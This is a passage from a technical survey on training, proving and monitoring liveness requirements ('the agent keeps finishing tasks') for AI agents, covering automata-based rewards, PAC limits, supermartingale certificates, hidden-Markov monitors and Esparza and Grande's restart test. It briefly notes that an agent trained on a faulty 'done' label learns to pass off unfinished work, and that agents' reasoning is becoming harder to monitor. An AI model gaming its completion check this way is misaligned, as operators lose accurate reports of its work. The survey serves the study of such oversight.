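- The first part contains no accepting transitions and may offer a choice of next state.
- The second part contains all the accepting transitions. It is deterministic, and no transition leads back to the first part.

For FG ¬search, the first part is a single state that loops on every letter. At any step, the automaton may jump to the second part, which has an accepting loop for every step without a search and no transition for a search. The jump is a guess that the agent has made its last search. One such guess per run is enough to express every ω-regular property.

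In training, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent, and it works like a commitment to stop searching. If the agent jumps and never searches again, it keeps passing accepting transitions. If it searches after jumping, it gets stuck and can receive no more reward. If it never jumps, it receives no reward.

The automaton must not require guesses about what the agent can't know yet. Suppose the automaton has to guess whether the next request will be a bug report or a question, and rejects the run if the guess is wrong. On every run, one of the guesses is right, so the automaton accepts the correct set of runs. But an agent that must guess before it sees the request will sometimes be wrong, and training would underestimate how well it can do. Hahn and colleagues use a translation that avoids this problem, and later papers call suitable automata "good for MDPs" (Markov decision processes).

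An earlier method used deterministic Rabin automata and derived rewards from one Rabin pair at a time. Hahn and colleagues show how this can fail on a grid where an agent must settle in either of two cells and avoid a third. The agent can always succeed by staying in whichever of the two it reaches first. But each cell has its own pair, so an agent rewarded for only one cell leaves the other and risks entering the forbidden cell. If every move is decided by a coin flip, this agent fails a third of the time. With a limit-deterministic automaton, the agent can wait until it reaches one of the two cells before committing to it.

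### What no finite amount of training can guarantee

The usual standard for how much training is enough is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The operator picks two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose chance of meeting the requirement is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

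A two-state example shows why this is impossible for GF done. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) adapted it from *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021). In terms of the running example, the agent is either working or permanently locked out. While it works, it finishes a task at every step with one of two tools. Tool A is harmless, but each use of tool B locks the agent out with probability p > 0. An agent that always uses A meets the requirement with probability one, but an agent that always uses B meets it with probability zero, because it is almost surely locked out eventually, however small p is.

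If p is one in a million, a learner that tries B 10,000 times has a 99 percent chance of never seeing a lockout, in which case the two tools look identical. The learner must also allow for a second environment in which A is the dangerous tool. No policy is close to optimal in both environments, so a learner that hasn't seen a lockout can only guess which tool is dangerous.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, turn this argument into a lower bound on the number of samples N:

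N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1.6 million samples when p is one in a million, and about 1.6 billion when p is one in a billion. Since p can always be smaller, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. In tests of several existing algorithms, the number of samples needed for a good policy rose steeply as p fell.

Yang and colleagues prove that a PAC guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth or falsity is always known after a fixed number of steps. This excludes F done, GF done and G(req → F done), as well as safety properties such as "never delete the backup". Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility result for safety properties. A timeout makes monitoring and blocking easier, but adding one doesn't necessarily make a property learnable. "Finish every task within 100 steps" still covers infinitely many tasks, so a rare lockout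 can violate it at any time. "Finish the first task by step 100" is learnable because the outcome is always known by step 100.

Ordinary discounted rewards do allow PAC guarantees, because they give little weight to the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always uses tool B loses only about 0.01 percent of its reward when p is one in a million. The two tools therefore score nearly the same, although one meets the requirement and the other almost surely doesn't. Alur and colleagues show that redesigning the reward can't fix this mismatch in general, because for some environments no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, ranks policies correctly by their chance of reaching a goal under all possible transition probabilities.

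How much this matters in practice depends on how long the agent will run. Over 10,000 steps, a one-in-a-million flaw causes a lockout in about 1 percent of runs, and if the operator needs only those 10,000 steps, the requirement is learnable. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms work well in practice without these guarantees, perhaps because realistic environments have more structure than the counterexamples.

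### Bounds that need one more number

One reply, from Perez and colleagues, is to let the number of samples depend on another property of the environment, the ε-recurrence time T. A run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps returning to every state in that group. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of such a group twice. In a decision process, T is the largest such number over all policies that choose each action from the current state alone. In the two-tool example, T grows as p shrinks.

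Their algorithm, ω-PAC, builds a model of the environment from samples. It treats every action it hasn't tried often enough as leading to certain success, which makes the agent try it. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for this optimistic model, runs it for T steps and updates the model. It stops when the policy can reach only well-tested actions within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the best policy, and the number of samples grows polynomially with T and the other parameters.

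The number of samples can be large even when it grows polynomially. In a grid example with 12 product states, four actions and a T of 19, the formula requires about 71 million samples of an action in a state before the algorithm counts it as known. Training took about 40 minutes, and every run that Perez and colleagues observed produced an optimal policy. They suspect that far fewer samples would be enough.

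An operator rarely knows T, which is the bigger difficulty. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T when the smallest nonzero transition probability is known. In their grid, that probability is 0.2 and the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value of T is 19.

### Translating to average reward

A second reply is to drop the bound on training time but keep the guarantee that learning eventually succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) does this by translating ω-regular requirements into long-run average reward.

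A reward that depends only on the current step isn't enough. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that goes once and a car that never goes behave the same in all but a few steps, so their average rewards are equal. Le and colleagues therefore use a reward machine, a finite-state device whose reward can also depend on earlier steps.

Their machine looks for loops in which the agent would satisfy the requirement forever. It assigns one action to each state on such a loop and stops giving reward if the agent does anything else, though discovering a new transition can restart the reward. Without the assigned actions, an agent that could always finish a task but never does would earn full reward. A run that settles into a good loop earns an average reward of 1, however slowly it goes round. In the bug-fixing example, testing can earn 1 and skipping at most 0.8, so this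 translation also ranks them correctly.

To learn the best policy, the algorithm solves a series of ordinary discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1 and ever higher accuracy. Le and colleagues prove that, with probability one, all its policies from some round on are optimal. This settled a question that Alur and colleagues had left open, but nobody can tell from the training data when that round has come. The machine can also be exponentially large, and the method assumes a finite number of states that the learner can see. (The next section deals with hidden states.)

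*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies the same approach to continuing tasks, without building a model of the environment. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes environments where the agent can be permanently locked out of a state.

Operators usually want other things besides completion, such as low cost. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) puts the Büchi requirement first and uses a discounted reward to choose among the policies that meet it. In its example, an agent earns 1 for each a and nothing for a b, but must produce infinitely many b's. There is no best policy, because postponing each b longer always earns slightly more. If b stands for finishing a task, the agent scores better by delaying it longer, so an operator who cares about delay has to include it in the reward.

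### Q-learning without a discount

Once Hahn's construction has turned Büchi acceptance into the problem of reaching a final state, a learner still has to solve that problem. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, present Quasar, which they describe as the first model-free algorithm proved to converge to an optimal policy for reaching a goal. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the chance of reaching the goal after action a in state s. When the action leads to state s′, it makes the update

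Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α shrinks with repeated visits. The estimate is fixed at 1 in goal states and at 0 in other final states.

Ordinary Q-learning converges because the discount shrinks errors at every update. Quasar has no discount, so its convergence proof uses the expected time until a run ends. If that time is at most T steps under every policy, an exact update multiplies a suitably weighted error by at most 1 − 1/T. The proof therefore requires that no policy can keep a run going forever.

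An agent that can idle forever breaks this condition, and idling forever is what a liveness requirement should prevent. Chang and Bansal's remedy is to merge each region where an agent could stay forever into one state before learning starts, which they did for three of their nine benchmarks. Merging requires knowing which transitions are possible, so the learner again needs a partial model of its environment. They say the most pressing next step is to handle general decision processes.

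The better of Quasar's two versions, which replays each run backwards, converged on all nine benchmarks within 36 hours. The earlier model-based method, Staged-PAC, kept its error below 0.01 on only two of them. On one of those two, which has 27,766 states, Staged-PAC needed 930 million samples, compared with seven million for Quasar.

The difference is smaller than that comparison suggests. In six benchmarks the correct answer is 1, and backward replay can set the estimate to 1 after one successful run. In a seventh the correct answer is 0.00002, and the estimate starts at 0, which is close enough. The remaining two needed about 10,000 and 10 million samples. Staged-PAC also computes upper and lower bounds on the answer, while Quasar gives only an estimate.

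None of the experiments described here trains a language model. Quasar stores a number for every combination of state and action, which would be impractical for a language-model agent because its state would include all the text in its context. As with STARs, the simplest place to try these methods would be a fixed workflow in which the language model does the work within each stage.

Training also makes labeling errors more dangerous than in monitoring. If the labeling function sometimes accepts unfinished work as done, Hahn's construction rewards the agent for producing such work, and a policy that does so forever gets the maximum score. With the automaton, the operator doesn't have to invent a reward, but the agent still learns to satisfy whatever test defines "done".

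### Proving completion with a quantity that falls on average

An operator who has a model of the system can try to prove that a policy finishes. The first section's proof, for systems without chance, needs a whole number that falls at every step, and there may be no such number if the agent adds work to its plan. In a system with probabilities, it can be enough for the number to fall on average. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value.

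Suppose an agent working on a task completes one open subtask with probability 0.7 at each step and discovers a new one with probability 0.3. The number of open subtasks falls by 0.4 per step on average. Since it can't fall below zero, the agent finishes with probability one, and a task with ten subtasks takes 10/0.4 = 25 steps on average. The same argument can show that the agent finishes task after task, even if the number of open subtasks jumps whenever a new task starts, as long as the expected jump stays below a fixed limit.

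The probabilities decide what kind of proof is possible:

| Chance of completing a subtask | Chance of discovering one | What happens to a task with ten subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | The agent finishes with probability one, after 25 steps on average |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The agent finishes with probability one, but the average wait is infinite |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | The agent finishes with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 percent |

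In the middle row, the number of subtasks doesn't fall on average, so the simple proof fails even though the agent almost surely finishes. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) introduces certificates that cover such cases. In theory, the strongest kind exists for every Markov chain that meets an ω-regular requirement with probability one. The paper gives a search algorithm for the second strongest kind.

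The last row needs a certificate that bounds a probability, and two papers from 2025 provide such certificates for ω-regular requirements. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) defines its certificates on the product of the system, which may have infinitely many states, and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) searches for a policy and its certificate together, using polynomials whose coefficients a solver tries to find. Such searches can fail even when the policy is good, because no polynomial of the chosen form fits. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the rule that the supermartingale must never be negative and reports a substantially higher success rate.

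A certificate is easier to trust than a long training run because a checker can verify it without repeating the search. But it applies only to the model of the system. If the model gives the agent a 0.7 chance of completing a subtask and the real chance is 0.45, the proof doesn't apply to the agent. A model that omits tool B's one-in-a-million lockout could likewise lead to a proof that the agent always finishes. Henzinger and colleagues' search also requires the system and its policy to be described by polynomial inequalities. Nobody can describe a language model that way, though an operator could describe the workflow around it, using success rates measured at each stage.

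## Raising alarms when the state is hidden but a model is known: monitors for hidden Markov chains

A model of a system is also useful after deployment, when an operator can watch the system but can't see whether it has failed. Without a model, no monitor can reach a verdict on GF done. But if a model gives the usual time between one done and the next, a much longer gap is evidence that the agent has stopped for good.

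### Two kinds of error

A hidden Markov chain is a Markov chain in which every state produces an output and the observer sees only the outputs. Suppose the bug-fixing agent always has another task waiting and its chain has three states. "Finishing" produces done, while "working" and "stuck" both produce an idle step, so an observer who sees an idle step can't tell which of the two states the agent is in. In normal operation, the agent finishes a task with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise keeps working. Once stuck, it never finishes another task.

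A monitor can raise a false alarm on a run that meets the requirement, or it can miss an alarm by never raising one on a run that violates it. CPS-VO's *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a project summary, measures false alarms by "acceptance accuracy" and missed alarms by "rejection accuracy".

A. Prasad Sistla and coauthors developed monitors of this kind for all ω-regular properties. Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues explain in *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (2020) that a monitor that knows the chain in advance can reject violating runs with probability one and still accept satisfying runs with positive probability.

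### How long to wait for the next done

The simplest monitor restarts a timer at every done and raises the alarm if the timer runs out. A stuck agent never produces another done, so this monitor catches every failure. A healthy agent goes k steps without a done with probability 0.8ᵏ, which is 10.7 percent for 10 steps and 1.2 percent for 20.

Those are the chances for a single wait, and a healthy agent starts a new wait after every done. If the operator fixes the wait at k steps, the chance of getting through n waits without a false alarm is (1 − 0.8ᵏ)ⁿ. This goes to zero as n grows, so over an infinite run the chance of a false alarm is 100 percent for any k. With k = 20, the chance of a false alarm is already 69 percent over 100 waits.

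Lengthening the wait after each done solves this. If the waits are 28, 29, 30 steps and so on, the total chance of a false alarm is at most

0.8²⁸ + 0.8²⁹ + 0.8³⁰ + … = 0.8²⁸ / 0.2 ≈ 0.0097,

or just under 1 percent for the whole infinite run. Every wait is still finite, so a stuck agent still sets off the alarm.

After a million dones, however, this monitor would wait over a million steps before reporting a failure. The waits can grow much more slowly if the operator makes the i-th wait just long enough that its chance of a false alarm is at most 0.01/(i(i + 1)). These chances add up to at most 1 percent, because 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + … = 1. The first wait is then 24 steps, and the wait after a million dones is 145 steps.

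For G(req → F done), the timer runs only while a task is open. For "if the tools keep responding, the agent keeps finishing tasks", the monitor can count tool responses instead of steps since the last done, so an unresponsive tool never sets off the alarm.

### When the model has the wrong rate

*Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2009) studies automata that choose their next state at random. One of its examples accepts a sequence of waits k₁, k₂, k₃, … exactly when the infinite product of the terms 1 − λ^kᵢ is greater than zero. With λ = 0.8, a healthy agent has some chance of never causing a false alarm exactly when this condition holds. The paper shows that no ordinary Büchi automaton recognizes these sequences, and that the set of accepted sequences changes whenever λ does.

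A schedule that works for one rate of done can therefore fail for another. Suppose the model gives a rate of 0.2 per step, but the agent has moved on to harder tasks and the true rate is 0.1:

| Waits | Wait after a million dones | False alarm at rate 0.2 | False alarm at rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 steps | 20 | certain | certain |
| 24 steps, then growing slowly | 145 | under 1% | certain |
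| 28 steps, then one more after each done | 1,000,028 | under 1% | 41% |

The slow schedule reports failures quickly because it has little slack, so an error in the rate ruins it.

Most alarms can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. If there is a 1 percent chance that the agent is already stuck when a 20-step wait begins, and a 1.15 percent chance that the wait runs out when the agent isn't stuck, then the chance that the agent is stuck after the wait runs out is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0115), or 47 percent.

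### Using likelihoods instead of a timer

Kiefer and Sistla (2015), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, use the whole model by splitting the chain into two, one for its failing runs and one for its healthy runs. The monitor computes the probability of the observed outputs under each chain. It raises the alarm when the probability under the healthy chain falls to a small fraction, such as 1 percent, of the probability under the failing chain. They prove that this monitor catches failing runs with probability one, and that its chance of a false alarm over an entire healthy run is at most the chosen fraction.

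The method covers other ω-regular properties by first combining the chain with a deterministic automaton, then classifying as good or bad each group of combined states that a run can never leave.

Both kinds of run must have positive probability. If the agent had the same small chance of getting stuck at every step, it would almost surely get stuck eventually, and a monitor that raised the alarm immediately would be right every time. Suppose instead that the agent can get stuck only during a trial period after an update. At each step of the period, it gets stuck with probability 0.01 and the period ends safely with probability 0.09, so one run in ten fails. With a threshold of 1 percent, the monitor raises the alarm after 26 idle steps if the last done came at step 1, but only after 73 if it came at step 101. The monitor waits longer after a later done, without a separate schedule, because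 a late failure is less likely and so requires stronger evidence.

As the section on TRAC showed, a labeler that keeps reporting false dones makes the two-state automaton accept a stalled run. A likelihood monitor can handle these errors by including them in its model. If the monitor has to decide whether an agent has been healthy or stuck from the start, again with a threshold of 1 percent, it detects a stuck agent after 21 steps when the labeler reports no false dones. When the labeler reports false dones at 1 percent of a stuck agent's steps, detection takes about 26 steps on average. At 15 percent, which is close to a healthy agent's done rate of 20 percent, detection takes about 550 steps.

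### Failures that no monitor can detect

If a stuck agent produced `done` as often as a healthy one and in the same patterns, no monitor could tell them apart. Even if the agents differ, one run may not be enough to distinguish them. If they differ only in how likely their first output is to be `done`, that output is weak evidence, and watching longer adds none. An operator who could restart the agent many times would eventually see the difference.

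Kiefer and Sistla call a system "monitorable" if, for every ε > 0, some monitor keeps the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed alarm both below ε. They show that this holds exactly when some set of infinite output sequences has probability one on failing runs and zero on healthy runs. In the running example, the sequences with only finitely many dones form such a set. An algorithm can check the condition in polynomial time, which corrects an earlier claim that the problem was undecidable. Counting dones isn't always enough, because the order of outputs can matter. For example, an agent that alternates between done and idle produces done as often as one that chooses between them by a fair coin flip at each step.

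Bollig studies hidden failures without using probabilities. A failure is diagnosable if the observer eventually becomes certain that it happened. The stuck agent's failure isn't diagnosable in this sense, because a healthy agent could stay silent for just as long. Even when a failure is diagnosable, there may be no limit on how long the diagnosis takes. In one of Bollig's examples, a telltale output always follows the error, but the delay can be arbitrarily long.

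### Lost, repeated and altered steps

So far, the observer has seen every output. Two papers from 2026 consider what happens when the log itself is unreliable. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define a logic for four kinds of error in the part of the run observed so far. Applying their definitions to the requirements from the first section shows which errors can change whether a run satisfies them:

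| Error in the log | F done | G(req → F done) | GF done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step appears twice | no | no | no |
| A step is missing | yes | yes | no |
| Two neighboring steps change places | no | yes | no |
| One step replaces another | yes | yes | no |

They don't affect GF done because it depends only on what happens in the long run. They can affect a monitor that raises an alarm based on the length of a silence. If every idle step appears twice in the log, a healthy agent reaches 20 recorded idle steps after 10 real ones, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 1.2 to 10.7 percent.

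*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) deals with gaps, where the observer knows that an event is missing but not which one. In its example, a Mars rover is due to receive a message from Earth every 30 minutes. When none arrives, the rover can infer that a message was lost. According to the model, a message to a rover in autonomous mode is a routine ping with probability 0.9, and otherwise a command to stop or change speed. The rover therefore lists the states it might now be in, with a probability for each. The paper's notation can express any hidden Markov chain and also protocols with infinitely many states.

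For the bug-fixing agent, a marked gap is harmless if losses are equally likely at every step, because the monitor can leave the gap out of its count. Unmarked losses are worse. If half of all steps are lost and the log shows them as idle, done appears at only 10 percent of steps, and a monitor that waits 20 steps raises a false alarm 12 percent of the time.

### Monitors that toss coins

In *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors*, Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan study how much a monitor gains from making random choices when it has no model of the system. Their monitors have finitely many states, choose the next state partly at random, and raise the alarm by entering a reject state that they never leave. The monitors' guarantees must hold for every possible run of the system, however unlikely.

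Deterministic monitors can detect violations only of safety properties. A randomized monitor that catches every violation with probability one, but may raise false alarms, can handle every ω-regular property that is a union of countably many safety properties. F done is such a property because it means "done by step 1, or by step 2, or by step 3", and so on. "The agent eventually stops searching" is another.

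For the second property, the monitor can raise the alarm with probability 0.01 at each search. An agent that searches forever then sets it off with probability one. An agent that stops after 10 searches has a 9.6 percent chance of a false alarm, and one that stops after 500 has a 99.3 percent chance. Both are allowed because the theory requires only that a false alarm never be certain. Chadha and colleagues also consider monitors whose chance of raising the alarm stays a fixed distance from some threshold on every run, which keeps good and bad runs clearly separated. These monitors can handle only ω-regular safety properties, so they lose the advantage over deterministic monitors.

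Randomizing the monitor doesn't help with GF done or G(req → F done). An ω-regular property is a countable union of safety properties only if a deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes its negation, and no such automaton recognizes "done occurs only finitely often" or "some request is never followed by done". Esparza and colleagues likewise note that a monitor with no information about a hidden chain can't give the guarantee described earlier for properties like GF done. For example, however long a timer first waits, some healthy agent needs longer.

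### Choosing actions without seeing the state

Like a monitor, an agent often can't see the full state of its surroundings, but it also has to act. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent chooses actions but sees only an output from each state.

Suppose the agent submits its work to a server. At each step, the server becomes ready with probability 0.2 and then stays ready until the next submission, but the agent can't see whether it is ready. Submitting to a ready server finishes a task, and submitting too early locks the agent out forever. This example restates the automaton of Baier and colleagues. If the agent waits kᵢ steps before its i-th submission, the probability that it keeps finishing tasks forever is the product of 1 − 0.8^kᵢ over all i. With the monitor's slowly growing waits, that probability is over 99 percent.

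An agent with finite memory can't keep lengthening its waits, so each submission carries at least some fixed risk, and the agent almost surely gets locked out eventually. This hardly matters in practice, because after a wait of 200 steps only about one submission in 2 × 10¹⁹ comes too early.

Finite memory makes a bigger difference to what an algorithm can work out in advance. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) give the full results in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*. They cover Büchi objectives, such as GF done, and co-Büchi objectives, which require the agent to stay within certain states from some point on, as in "eventually stop searching".

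| Does the agent have a strategy that achieves … | Unlimited memory | Finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| a Büchi objective with probability 1? | decidable | decidable |
| a Büchi objective with probability above 0? | undecidable | decidable |
| a co-Büchi objective with probability 1? | undecidable | decidable |
| a co-Büchi objective with probability above 0? | decidable | decidable |
| either objective with at least a given probability, such as 0.95? | undecidable | undecidable |

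"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model, though the question may still be easy for some models. All the decidable entries are EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model. If the agent can see the state, an algorithm can answer the two questions that are undecidable in the second and third rows in polynomial time.

The first row is favorable for an agent that must keep finishing tasks, because it covers the strongest version of that requirement. The agent needs to track only the set of states it might be in, and with ten states there are at most 1,023 such sets. Co-Büchi objectives can require more memory. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent has two actions, and the set of possible states never changes after the first step. Always taking the same action fails, and so does choosing at random, but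 alternating the two actions succeeds with probability one. The agent must therefore remember its last action, even though this doesn't narrow down the set of possible states. Their upper bound on the memory needed is 2⁶ⁿ memory states for n states, or about 10¹⁸ when n is ten.

The last row matters most to an operator who would accept a 95 percent chance of success, and finite memory doesn't help there. Even a rough answer can be impossible to compute. If an agent sees nothing while it acts and must reach a goal by the end of a finite run, no algorithm can always distinguish models where some plan succeeds at least 99 percent of the time from models where every plan succeeds at most 1 percent.

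### The missing model of failure

All these methods except the coin-tossing monitors need a model of the system. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) checks whether a small automaton raises the alarm on exactly the unsafe runs, and it assumes full access to an adequate model of the system and its sensors. That assumption is plausible for a pump that breaks down in only a few ways, which engineers have studied for years.

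An operator of a language-model agent can measure part of the Markov model from past logs, which show how often the agent finishes tasks in normal operation, at least on similar work. The logs provide much less information about what the agent's outputs look like after a failure. If one task in 10,000 leaves the agent stuck in some new way, an operator with logs of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of never having seen it. An update to the underlying language model may also introduce failures that no earlier log contains.

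Silence is also the easiest failure to model. An agent that starts submitting poor work, by contrast, may report "done" as often as before. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) doesn't need a full model and gives a true-or-false verdict with a confidence level, but it needs a known lower bound on the chain's transition probabilities. The restart test in the next section needs no model, but the tester has to recognize when the system returns to an earlier state. An agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the hidden state, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

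## Finding runs that never finish in a black box: the restart test of Esparza and Grande

Before deployment, an operator can stop and restart the agent at any time, and so can look for failures even without a model of failure. Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing ω-Regular Properties in Markov Chains by Restarting*, showed how to use restarts to reach a run with a chosen ω-regular property, but their tester has to recognize when the system returns to an earlier state. Esparza and Grande (2023), in *Black-Box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems*, removed that condition. Their tester doesn't know the system's states, how many there are, or any of the probabilities. At each step it sees only the facts that the requirement mentions, such as req and done, and can do nothing except restart the system.

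The system is an unknown finite Markov chain, and the test comes with this guarantee:

If violating runs have positive probability, then with probability 1 the tester restarts only finitely many times, and the run after the last restart violates the requirement.

This is easy for a safety property such as "never delete the backup". The tester runs the system for n steps after the n-th restart and stops restarting once a violation appears. A violation of G(req → F done) never appears in a finite record, so the tester needs another reason to let a run continue.

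### Describing the violations with Rabin pairs

The tester describes the violating runs with the Rabin condition from the first section. A deterministic automaton reads the run, and the run is a violation if, for at least one Rabin pair (E, F), the automaton visits E infinitely often and F only finitely often. The two-state machine with E = {owed} and F = {clear} is enough for stalling.

Here are the pairs for four requirements. The last column gives the condition under which the tester restarts.

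| Requirement | Violating runs | E | F | Restart if the second half of the run has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(req → F done) | The automaton stays in "owed" from some point on | owed | clear | a visit to "clear" |
| GF done | done occurs only finitely often | every step | steps with done | a done |
| The agent eventually stops searching | The agent searches infinitely often | steps with a search | none | no search |
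| If a tool keeps responding, the agent keeps finishing tasks | The tool responds infinitely often, but done occurs only finitely often | steps with a response | steps with done | a done, or no response |

### The test, step by step

The tester first chooses a function f that grows without limit, such as f(n) = n. After the n-th restart, the test works as follows:

1. Run the system for 2f(n) steps.
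2. Look at the second half of everything since the restart. If it contains a visit to E and no visit to F, run another 2f(n) steps and repeat this check.
3. Otherwise, restart.

If there are several Rabin pairs, the second half must pass for at least one of them. The test needs very little memory, because a program only has to store when the automaton last visited each set.

Take GF done, an agent that always has another task waiting, and f(n) = n. After four restarts, the blocks are eight steps long. This is how the test treats two runs:

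| Steps so far | Steps checked | Only done at step 3 | done at steps 3 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 to 8 | continue | continue |
| 16 | 9 to 16 | continue | restart |
| 24 | 13 to 24 | continue | |
| 32 | 17 to 32 | continue | |

(With f(n) = n, the very first run would have blocks of zero steps, so the tester should give it blocks of two.)

The first run continues for as long as the agent stays silent. A done in the first n steps never causes a restart, but any later done causes one at the next check, because it then falls in the second half of the run. The tester therefore restarts every run on which the agent keeps finishing tasks, and lets a stalled run continue if its last done came within the first n steps. Early in the test, it also restarts some runs that have really stalled. For example, a run that stalls after a done at step 6 is restarted when n is 4 but continues when n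 is 6.

Suppose an agent stalls in 10 percent of its runs, always within the first 50 steps, and otherwise finishes a task with probability 0.2 at each step. From the 50th restart on, each new run has at least a 10 percent chance of being the last. Including the earlier, shorter runs, the tester reaches the last restart after at most about 3,500 steps on average.

The test fails if f is constant. Suppose f(n) is always 50, and the agent finishes a task at each of its first 60 steps and then stalls. Every run is a violation, but every run also has a done after step 50, so the tester restarts forever. Esparza and Grande use a similar example to prove that f must grow without limit, and they also prove that any such f works. A fixed limit on silence, like a deadline, has the opposite problem because a slow agent looks stalled even though it finishes every task.

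The growing second half matters most when a violating run is one where something keeps happening. Suppose the tester is looking for an agent that never stops searching, and the agent searches with probability 0.2 at each step. If the tester checked only the latest 20 steps each time, each check would have about a 1.2 percent chance of finding no search, so the tester would eventually restart even an agent that searches forever. With growing halves and n = 20, the chances of finding no search are 0.8²⁰, 0.8⁴⁰, 0.8⁶⁰ and so on, which add up to about 1.2 percent over the whole infinite run. Monitors that have a model of the system lengthen their waits for the same reason.

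### Why the restarts end

A run of a finite Markov chain eventually settles in a group of states and keeps visiting all of them. If each state of the chain includes the Rabin automaton's current state, every such group is either violating or compliant. With one Rabin pair, a violating group contains a state from E and none from F.

The proof uses two numbers that the tester doesn't need to know. The progress radius R is a number of steps within which progress is always possible. From any state that can still reach a violating group, some path of at most R steps gets there, and from any state inside a violating group, some path of at most R steps reaches E. The same holds for compliant groups, where progress inside the group means reaching F. (If a compliant group has no state from E, any step counts as progress.) The progress probability P is a lower bound on the chance of making this progress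 within R steps. The probability that a run makes no progress during k stretches of R steps is therefore at most (1 − P)ᵏ.

Now consider a run that can still reach a violating group. The tester restarts it by mistake only if one of three things happens:

- The run doesn't reach the group in its first f(n) steps.
- The run reaches the group in time, but the first check finds no visit to E.
- A later check finds no visit to E.

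The first two each become exponentially less likely as f(n) grows. The third does too, because the halves keep getting longer and the chances form a geometric series. Esparza and Grande bound the total probability by 3(1 − P)^(⌊f(n)/R⌋ − 1).

Let p be the probability that a run violates the requirement. If the tester has already restarted n − 1 times, the chance of an n-th restart is at most

1 − p · (1 − 3(1 − P)^(⌊f(n)/R⌋ − 1)).

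Once f(n) is large enough, this is below 1 − p/2. A tester who restarted forever would miss infinitely many chances of at least p/2 each, which has probability zero. With probability one, the last run is also noncompliant, because a compliant run enters a compliant group, and eventually its second half lies entirely inside that group and fails the check.

If p is zero, the tester restarts forever. It can never determine whether the system has no violations or the next run will violate the property.

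### How long the test takes

For f(n) = nᶜ, where c is a positive whole number, the expected number of steps before the last restart is at most of the order of

(R/P)^(1 + 1/c) + (1/p)^(c + 1).

The first term is large when it takes many steps to tell what kind of run the system is on, and the second is large when violations are rare. Both exponents are 2 when c = 1, and they are about 1.33 and 4 when c = 3. A larger c is therefore better for slow systems but worse when violations are rare. If one run in 10,000 stalls, and does so early, the tester needs about 200 million steps on average to reach the last restart with c = 1, and about 4 trillion with c = 2.

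For every c, Esparza and Grande construct chains on which no other black-box test has a better order of growth. So a tester who knows nothing about R/P or p has no reason to prefer one c over another.

If f grows exponentially, the tester reaches long runs quickly, but the expected number of steps can be infinite. Suppose f(n) = 2ⁿ and p = 0.1. After n restarts, a compliant run takes at least 2 · 2ⁿ steps before the tester rejects it, and the chance of getting that far is at least 0.9ⁿ. Each further restart doubles the number of steps but reduces the chance of getting that far by only 10 percent, so the contributions to the expected number of steps grow like 1.8ⁿ and their sum is infinite. The restarts still end with probability 1. For slower exponential growth, the same thing happens at a smaller p. Esparza and colleagues had found a similar problem in the earlier test, where doubling a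 threshold after each restart gives no finite bound in general.

### Benchmarks with up to 500 million states

On artificial chains where Esparza and Grande could set R/P and p, the number of steps grew roughly as the formula predicts. The fitted exponents for its growth as p fell were 2.23, 3.06 and 3.96 for c = 1, 2 and 3.

They also ran the test on models from a standard benchmark suite and compared it with the two methods from 2021, which observe every state. Both methods check for a group of states that the run seems unable to leave and that would make the run violate the property. The cautious method restarts once the run has gone round such a group a fixed number of times. The bold method raises that number each time the suspected group changes. The table gives the average number of steps before the last restart.

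| Model | States | Restart test (c = 2) | Bold method | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nand | 70 million | 18,827 | 10,583 | 6,900 |
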